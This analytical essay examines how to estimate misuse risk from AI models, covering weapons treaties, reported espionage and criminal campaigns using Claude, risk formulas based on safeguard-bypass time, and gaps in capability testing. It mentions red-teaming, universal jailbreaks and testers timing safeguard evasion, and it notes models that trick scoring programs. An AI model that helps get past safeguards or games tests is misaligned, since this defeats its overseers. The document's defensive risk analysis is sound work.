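International law already bans biological and chemical weapons by purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and amounts consistent with that purpose. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon if an army releases it over a trench.

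A fixed list of banned substances would have outlawed useful chemicals and missed harmful ones that chemists had yet to invent. The chemical treaty does contain lists, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check, but they don't limit what counts as a weapon. If someone made one of the new molecules from the Raleigh team's file to poison people, the treaty's definition would cover it even though it isn't on any list.

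Under this criterion, someone still has to establish the purpose. Type and quantity help, since a laboratory testing gas masks needs grams of a nerve agent, not tonnes. Requests to a model seldom offer a comparable clue, because a researcher and an attacker may each need only one correct answer. A ban based on purpose can also fail badly without inspection. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then ran an enormous weapons programme behind a network of apparently civilian institutes. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

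### From possible misuse to actual misuse

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) turn the concern with actors into a procedure for assessing a possible misuse in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

The plausibility stage establishes whether a system can do the harmful task even once. Testers usually find out by red-teaming, which means acting as a hostile user and trying to make the system misbehave. A success does not show whether anyone would bother to use the system this way. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to produce them. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but, as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine. Later studies that did had more mixed results.

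At the performance stage, researchers measure how well the system does the task, how reliably, at what cost, and by how much it beats the alternatives. A tool that is expensive and unreliable, and whose malware is no better than what criminals can already get, is unlikely to attract many of them. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner made a useful measurement of performance in a field experiment, sending 7,132 American state legislators letters written either by people or by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often, so someone who wanted to fake public opinion would have had good reason to use a language model.

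*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a fuller way to assess marginal risk. An analyst should first describe the threat, the risk that already exists without open-weight models, and the current defences against it. Next, the analyst should present the evidence of added risk, how easily society could defend against it, and the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies skipped some of these steps. Using the method themselves, they judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low, at that time, for the automated discovery of software flaws. The method's results therefore do not always favour the model, and they can go out of date quickly.

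The last stage, observed use, covers what people do with the system. Goldstein and Sastry propose that investigators record who uses it, for what purpose and how often. For instance, testers might worry about terrorists designing a new chemical, then find that terrorists mostly use the model to coordinate timing and communications. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot suggests that developers have prepared better for requests about weapons than for requests about operations. The models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about evading detection, planning and autonomous operations.

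Analysts are prone to this error because they tend to assume adversaries will think as they do. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. That threat did not materialise, and the lasting problem was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make a similar criticism of tests of hacking skill. Risk assessors normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A hacking test identifies the hazard and gives some evidence of frequency, since attackers prefer tools that work. But frequency also depends on whether the model cuts attackers' costs, lets them reach more victims, makes expertise unnecessary or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on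 who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people become attackers because of it.

The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though phishing seemed to meet all four conditions for adoption. The non-profit Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. They also cite the computer scientist Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, testing whether a model can write a convincing email may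 measure a skill that some scammers do not want.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The low adoption that Lukošiūtė and Swanda described did not last. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

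Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that a group the company calls GTG-20006 used Claude at every point in its operations. The group's targets and methods fit Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations and was particularly interested in Ukraine and military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also automated repairs to its malicious software, so that AI agents began work on a new version whenever a security product detected the old one.

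Criminals worked in much the same way. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, using AI agents for nearly all the work. Another attack went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Analysts who insist on evidence of real actors now have plenty of it for cyberattacks. The same evidence makes it harder to judge a threat by the type of actor. Anthropic found that the way of working it had documented in November had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. The company says investigators can no longer rely on sophistication as a sign of a well-resourced group, as they used to. An estimate of what lone criminals will attempt, based on what they managed in 2024, would now be much too low.

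Extremists are also using the models. By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Those links don't show that AI caused the deaths, and some of the attackers would presumably have killed without a chatbot's help. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, in some cases with drones.

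There is no comparable record for biological weapons. In its September report, Anthropic flagged five cases of biological work with potential weapons applications but, as EconoTimes notes, did not claim that the users intended harm. McCallum, the head of MI5, described AI's potential to change the threat from biological weapons as "not yet realised" and reported no case of it, but he said he would give this misuse the greatest weight. MI5 investigates particular people and groups, so his ranking shows that even analysts who focus on actors can put severity ahead of frequency.

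### What a misjudged threat can cost

People who defend the actor-first view often point to the harm done by preparing for attackers who never come. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Just before the invasion in March 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction together were a fundamental assault on "our way of life". The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

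Iraq is an awkward example for the actor-first side, however, because Western analysts' firm view of Saddam Hussein's intent distorted their estimate of his capability. They had a fair idea of his ambitions, and the Survey Group also concluded that he hoped to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. But they wrongly inferred from those ambitions that he already had weapons. Because they assumed he was hiding a programme, they treated ambiguous purchases, such as aluminium tubes suited to ordinary rockets, as proof of one. Inspectors were in a better position to measure his capability.

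The consequences are usually less dramatic than a war. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call a belief an "availability cascade" when it seems more plausible each time people repeat it, which leads them to repeat it more. Fear of cyberterrorism may be an example. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States. By mid-2026 nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although terrorists had killed many people with knives and vehicles in the meantime.

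Researchers can misdirect their effort in the same way. In 2013 a computer science paper showed that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an image-recognition program misidentify it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found more than 7,700 later works on such pictures that cited the paper. They knew of no documented case in which an attacker had used the technique to cause harm in a working product, and people who wanted to fool a camera tended to wear a mask instead.

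Investigating imagined attackers also takes time away from investigating real ones. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5's caseload of threats from foreign states has quadrupled in a decade, and that the service now devotes more resources to them than at any time since the Cold War. McCallum responded by setting up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on experts from several bodies to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). The centre's staff will need evidence about models as well as suspects, since they cannot learn from secret intelligence on a plot how capable the plotters' chatbot is at chemistry.

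### What a count of cases misses

An analyst who relies on observed misuse sees only the misuse that somebody detects. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that people who misuse a model generally try to hide it, so the known cases are a skewed sample. For open-weight models, investigators have to rely on public traces, leaked chats, criminal forums and interviews. Court cases often arrive months or years after the conduct they describe. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical, so nobody can use them to calculate how common misuse is.

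Even the identity of a detected actor can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting customers would not have stopped them, because the key belonged to a legitimate business. States also work through other people. McCallum said that Russia was paying criminals and exploiting naive volunteers, so the person at the keyboard may not want to harm the country or know who benefits.

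Safeguards create a second problem, because they suppress the behaviour that analysts want to count. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Attackers may not have needed these models, the company's most capable, because its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models served them well enough. But Fable and Mythos also have safeguards that greatly reduce their help with harmful cyber tasks, so the lack of cases may mean that the safeguards work. If so, removing them because nobody was misusing the models could soon lead to misuse. Comparing Fable and Mythos with equally capable models that lack safeguards would be a natural test, but people mostly run such models where no developer can observe their use.

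An unprecedented catastrophe is harder still to assess from a count. If attacks of some kind occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives a rate of about 3/n, which statisticians use as a rough upper limit when they have seen no events. No terrorist killed more than a thousand people with a biological weapon in the 50 years from 1970 to 2019, which is compatible with a rate as high as 0.06 a year, or about one such attack every 17 years. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and four years without such an attack would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.75 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the absence of such an attack since chatbots became common is very weak evidence that they have not changed the odds. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, whereas McCallum is concerned that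 AI will raise it.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If analysts underestimate phishing, they will see the error in complaints within months, and banks and email providers can respond. If they underestimate the chance of an engineered pandemic, they may not discover the error until one happens. For that kind of harm, analysts have to rely mostly on the plausibility and performance stages, because testers can complete them before a model's release.

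## The case for combining both with time

Tests before release show what a model could do for an attacker, and records of past misuse show who attacks and how. Some researchers would estimate capability and intent separately, then combine the estimates by taking time into account. On this third view, a latent capability adds to risk only to the extent that someone who wants to use it can get it working before anyone stops them.

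Keeping the estimates separate has a practical advantage, because different people hold the evidence for each. Police and intelligence services know most about intent, while developers know most about their own safeguards. A combined figure would not show which estimate had changed, as is the case for nuclear latency.

### An invented example

Singer's formula multiplied capability by intent and had no term for time. A version with time in it is

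expected attacks = actors with intent × chance of restoring the capability before a response × chance of turning it into harm

The middle term compares reactivation time with response time. A hypothetical case shows how much the risk depends on this comparison. Each year, 20 people set out to misuse a model that a company serves online. The company takes 72 hours to notice each person and close their account. Anyone who restores the capability before the account is closed has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out an attack with it.

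Suppose also that reactivation times follow an exponential distribution. This means that someone who has not yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next hour, however long they have been trying. If the mean is m hours, the chance of succeeding within 72 hours is

P(restored in time) = 1 − e^(−72/m)

With a mean of 10 hours, this chance is 99.9 per cent, and the company should expect 20 × 0.999 × 0.05, or about 1 attack a year. With a mean of 2,000 hours, the chance is 3.5 per cent, and the company should expect about 0.035 attacks a year, or one every 28 years. The model is equally capable in both cases, and the same 20 people want to misuse it.

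Responding faster helps much more when reactivation is slow. If the company closes accounts after 24 hours instead of 72, expected attacks fall by about two-thirds when reactivation takes 2,000 hours on average, but by only 9 per cent when it takes 10. A company whose safeguards last ten hours on average has to close accounts within about seven hours to prevent half of the attacks, and within about one hour to prevent 90 per cent.

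The exponential distribution is a convenient simplification that probably overestimates the chance of finishing a long job in the first few days. An actor who has to finish many tasks in sequence has almost no chance of completing 2,000 hours of work in 72 hours. But the calculation underestimates the risk from sharing. If each of the 20 actors has a 3.5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 51 per cent, and that person could pass the method to the rest.

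### When nobody is watching

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never trigger a response, because the developer cannot see how they use it and the police have no reason to investigate. Only their own patience may then limit how long they keep trying. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long people would persist, with dieters and gym members as a rough check. Of those who would spend at least a month trying to make a biological weapon, Righetti expects 32 per cent to last three months, 16 per cent to last six and 8 per cent to last a year.

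Suppose, in the invented example, that actors with a downloaded model give up after 1,000 hours on average, again with an exponential distribution. The chance that an actor restores the capability before giving up is then 1,000 / (1,000 + m).

| Expected attacks a year (invented figures) | Mean reactivation time of 10 hours | Mean reactivation time of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Served online, response after 72 hours | 1.0 | 0.035 |
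| Downloaded, no response, actors give up after 1,000 hours on average | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Downloaded, no response, nobody gives up | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Increasing the time actors need from 10 hours to 2,000 prevents 96 per cent of attacks on the online model. For the downloaded model, it prevents two-thirds of attacks if actors lose patience, and none in the long run if they don't. Even then, the delay gives defenders time to prepare, since 2,000 hours is 12 weeks of continuous work. But a developer cannot claim as much protection from a long reactivation time for an open-weight model as for a model it serves online.

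The first term is quite likely to be wrong by a factor of ten, and if 200 people intend harm instead of 20, every number in the table rises tenfold. Righetti estimates that 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates would try to make an epidemic virus in a given year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.003 to 0.3. More careful testing of the model would not narrow that range. Past cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 per million, while publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti used as another guide to rare violence, suggested about 0.1.

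Comparisons between models can hold even if the estimated number of actors is wrong. Whether there are 2 intending actors or 200, the formula gives about one twenty-eighth as many attacks for the online model with a 2,000-hour mean as for the one with a 10-hour mean. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing between safeguards than for forecasting attacks, provided that the number of actors does not depend on how easy the model is to misuse.

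### Published attempts to put numbers on it

Nuclear researchers tried something similar more than a decade ago. NSSPI, a nuclear security centre at Texas A&M University, wanted a tool to help the International Atomic Energy Agency decide where to send its inspectors. The tool that D. J. Sweeney built for *Nuclear Weapons Latency* represents a bomb programme as a network of tasks. Each task starts once the tasks it depends on are complete and takes a random time drawn from an estimated range. Repeated simulations produce a spread of possible completion times.

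The project was meant to include a state's motives, but the simulation starts after the state has decided to build the bomb. Analysts must also know the possible routes and estimate how long each step takes. Sweeney tried letting the simulated state choose its route according to its preferences. This might improve the estimate in some cases, but it required many more assumptions.

Nobody can test such a tool by experiment, so Sweeney checked it against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes. He found that the engineer A. Q. Khan changed Pakistan's route to the bomb but may have made little difference to how long it took. The tool also showed that commercial uranium enrichment or either of two methods of reprocessing spent fuel would shorten South Korea's time to a weapon, with enrichment having the largest effect. Governments can use that result without settling whether South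 Korea wants a bomb.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply the idea of time to AI models more directly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They estimate the yearly harm as

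risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience.

The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. The developer pays skilled testers to get around the safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. Suppose a novice could do the necessary work in 30 days with an unprotected model, but needs another 20 days to evade safeguards. The novice's chance of success on day 50 is then the same as it would have been on day 30 without safeguards, and anyone who gives up between those days never reaches that point. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to get the uplift.

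Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure, in which someone finds a universal jailbreak after the model's release. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices still have a lot of other work to do. A developer that repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would be in time. Both figures are illustrative, and the one-month response is an arbitrary placeholder for what a real developer could manage. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. A one-month response would be too slow to stop an attack like the three-hour cloud takeover that Anthropic reported in September.

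The most detailed figures concern cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models for SaferAI, a non-profit, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each multiplies four quantities: the number of actors, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. As the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends, the team first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve security problems of a given difficulty.

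Nine security experts answered those questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the team had a Claude model simulate five different experts. The results suggested that the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses appeared to fall in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Where the team could compare human and simulated estimates of the increase in risk, the human ones were sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

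The human experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of actors than about the chance of success at each step. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of actors has no such limit. Even so, the experts disagreed most about the kind of quantity that changes the overall result proportionally.

SaferAI's risk models also leave out the chance that an attacker gains access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, which is the term that matters most to the third view. They assume full access, on the grounds that determined people could already get around most safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the term and expect it to matter more as safeguards improve. The risk models also leave out most of what defenders might do. According to another companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), attackers adapt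 to new defences so readily that models built on past data soon go out of date.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for access with a single multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, lower for a model restricted to trusted customers, and can be higher for an open-weight model. This is simple enough for a regulator to apply to several companies, but it merges reactivation time, response time and patience into one number, which the team chose for illustration. Their starting figure for the annual cost of cybercrime, $500 billion, is also uncertain, since it comes from an estimate ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, the team judged the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

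A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that analysts learn much by multiplying experts' guesses about individual actors by the number of actors and attacks. The commenter argues that risk estimates in nuclear safety rely far more on modelling, but still wants experts to explain their figures so that others can check them. SaferAI's results support both points, since the totals are shaky but the breakdown shows where the experts disagree.

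### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Anthropic has records of real attackers and used them to build a score with a different purpose. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a score from 0 to 100, made up of three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
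|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's intent is, their technical skill, intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the interface lets the actor automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Classical formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any one is zero, the result is zero, as in Singer's formula. Multiplying is reasonable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues add the components because they want to know which accounts deserve attention, and they describe two situations in which multiplying would hide something important.

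In one case, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread between computers. A score that multiplies the factors would be zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though the model has shown that it can produce a dangerous program. In another case, someone with clearly malicious intent uses Claude to build working malware, but investigators have found no victim. The score would again be zero, even though investigators could still prevent the harm.

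These are good reasons to examine an account, but the resulting score is not a probability of attack. An account with full marks for threat and vulnerability and none for impact would score 70. An account that scores 80 is not twice as likely to cause harm as one that scores 40, and adding up the 832 scores would not give the expected number of attacks. The score also does not include time, though investigators who use it to start with the most worrying accounts will respond to those sooner.

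The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise partly to attackers using AI for more work inside networks they had already broken into. The 54 actors who used AI to move from one part of a victim's network to another had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Better detection may also have contributed. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the figures do not show how the whole population of attackers changed.

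Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between them, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. Removing the points for skill did not change the order of the top six accounts. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

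The weak link suggests that an analyst cannot safely dismiss unskilled attackers, but it may understate how much skill matters. Claude graded each actor's skill from their prompts and use of tools. A skilled attacker who breaks the work into innocent-looking requests is also less likely to appear among the banned accounts. If Anthropic caught such a person, their hidden intent could lower their threat score.

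### When the factors depend on each other

The terms in the combined formula probably affect one another, because an easier attack is likely to attract more people. This makes the formula harder to use than if each term could change independently. Righetti points out that someone who expects a biological weapon to take a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success, has less reason to start than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20 per cent chance. Murray and colleagues also note that a higher success rate may draw in more attackers. For simplicity, Clymer and colleagues assume in their simulation that a published jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts.

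In the invented example, reducing the mean reactivation time from 2,000 hours to 10 made attacks on the online model 28 times as frequent. If the easier route also doubled the number of people who tried, attacks would be about 56 times as frequent. A developer that treated the number of people who try as fixed would undervalue its safeguards.

Righetti builds some of this dependence into a model of individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model separates people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. Righetti then considers a future AI system that gives much better help with laboratory work and attack planning, without further safeguards. In that scenario, the rate of intent doubles among the graduates and among everyone else, but stays the same among the biologists, who were already the most likely to try.

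The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which intent is rarer. The 90 per cent range for the 1.0 per cent figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the model is more useful for understanding how the factors interact than for estimating the risk.

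Other forecasts also suggest that risk would grow more slowly than ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models reached several hypothetical levels of ability. These forecasts concern events that have not happened, so they cannot confirm Righetti's model, but they do not support the idea that risk rises in strict proportion to capability.

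Skill creates another kind of dependence, since the people who can restore a capability quickly are often the people who can use it. Suppose 2 of the 20 actors are experts. Each expert has a 90 per cent chance of restoring the capability in time and a 32 per cent chance of then turning it into an attack. For the other 18, the chances are 10 per cent and 2 per cent. The averages across all 20 are 18 per cent and 5 per cent, and multiplying these together and then by 20 gives 0.18 attacks a year. Calculating each group separately and adding the results gives 0.61, more than three times as many, and nearly all of those attacks come from the two experts.

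Experts may also be better at hiding their intent. They can spread their work over several accounts or give a plausible professional reason for it, which lengthens the response time and keeps them out of the count of known actors. An analyst who uses the average response time for everyone will underestimate it most for experts, who are also the most likely to succeed.

A stronger safeguard on a model served online can both lengthen reactivation time and shorten response time, because an actor has to try more often and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. This dependence between the two times helps the defender. Clymer and colleagues include the effect by adding time whenever a tester does something that would have led to a ban. The effect doesn't apply to a downloaded copy, where failed attempts don't alert anyone.

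Analysts can deal with much of the dependence by estimating each group separately, as Righetti does with education and SaferAI does with the skill and resources behind an attack. But they then need to know how many people in each group have intent. In the example with two experts, an undetected third expert would add 0.29 attacks a year, more than the original calculation predicted for all 20 actors together.

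## How much capability tests miss

Every estimate of misuse risk needs a measure of what the model can do, usually from tests before release. A tester gives the model a set of tasks with certain instructions, tools and spending limits, and counts how many it completes. Completing a task without cheating shows that the model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the task is beyond the model or that the tester didn't find conditions under which it would succeed. A score is therefore a lower bound on what someone could get the model to do on the same tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim describes only a test configuration unless it also states how the testers elicited the capability.

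A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model solved the tasks legitimately. A model that saw the answers during training, or that tricks the scoring program, scores higher than it should. Scores can also overstate a model's real-world ability because tests are tidier than real work. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, checks runs for cheating before it publishes a result. Even so, METR (2026) warns that it is hard to write automatically graded tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, because developers train their models on tasks of the same kind. A score can therefore understate what the model could do on the test and still overstate what it would do for a criminal.

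### Weak prompts and missing tools

Poor instructions are the simplest cause of an elicitation gap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model and put them on a common scale:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as using five times the training compute would have.

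On one set of language tests, showing a model a few solved examples improved its results as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would have, though the gain was smaller on other tests. Asking it to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many tests. Neither technique required further training. Tools helped about as much. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. With a program that let it explore several solutions and test its own code, GPT-3.5 did better on a coding test than GPT-4 with basic prompting, but cost roughly 80 times as much to run as usual.

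Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one test is weak evidence of a gain on others. A calculator, for example, does nothing for a model's knowledge of chemistry. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so testers can't expect the same gains from those two techniques.

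Testers still have to find a good set-up for each new model. METR's staff do this on a small set of practice tasks, choosing the software that connects the model to its tools and fixing failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set, so that adjustments made to suit the practice tasks can't inflate the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a checklist, which it describes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot, check that the model is using its tools properly, and report both the techniques that worked and those that failed.

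### Too few tries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may fail a task once and complete it the next time. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time will probably fail a single test, but it has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. AISI's long attempts at hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average, so 100 of them would cost about $1,000.

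A run of failures proves less than it seems to. If a tester sees no successes in 50 tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This is the rate at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05. An actor who made 100 tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

| Tester's tries, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance that an actor succeeds at that rate in 100 tries |
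|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 6% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that an actor has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 58 times as many tries as the actor will make, and all of them must fail. METR makes six tries per task. That is reasonable for measuring average performance over a hundred or more tasks, but six failures at one dangerous task are very little evidence about it.

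The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because repeated tries are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model averages 2 per cent because it always completes two tasks in 100 and never completes the others, an actor gains nothing by repeating the other 98. Testers need to look at each task separately to know whether this is the case.

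Extra tries help an actor less if they can't tell which one worked. In 2022 the developers of AlphaCode, a model that writes programs, had it produce many candidate solutions to each problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. With this check, a small version that produced a million candidates beat one that had taken about 100 times as much computing to train but produced only a thousand. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on difficult academic questions and let them submit repeated answers. Resubmitting raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. The 9-point figure overstates the benefit to an actor who can't check answers, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct.

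Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether each attempt works, but someone with 100 different answers to a biology question may need an expert or a laboratory to find the right one.

These calculations apply only to the prompts and tools the tester used. A thousand failures with poor instructions put no statistical limit on the success rate with good ones.

### Small computing budgets

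To save money, testers usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) a model may read and write on each attempt. The cap used to matter little because models soon got stuck. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed for hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, and each attempt at that limit cost less than $60.

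In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, and the total increase could put a model over a safety threshold.

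Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a given success rate. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60 per cent faster. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions, and a week's work billions. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

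This part of the gap matters for misuse because an operator can close it with money alone. In tests of seven models on two simulated attacks, AISI found that increasing token use from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

The effect is much weaker on some other kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers normally use with much larger ones:

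| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
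| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

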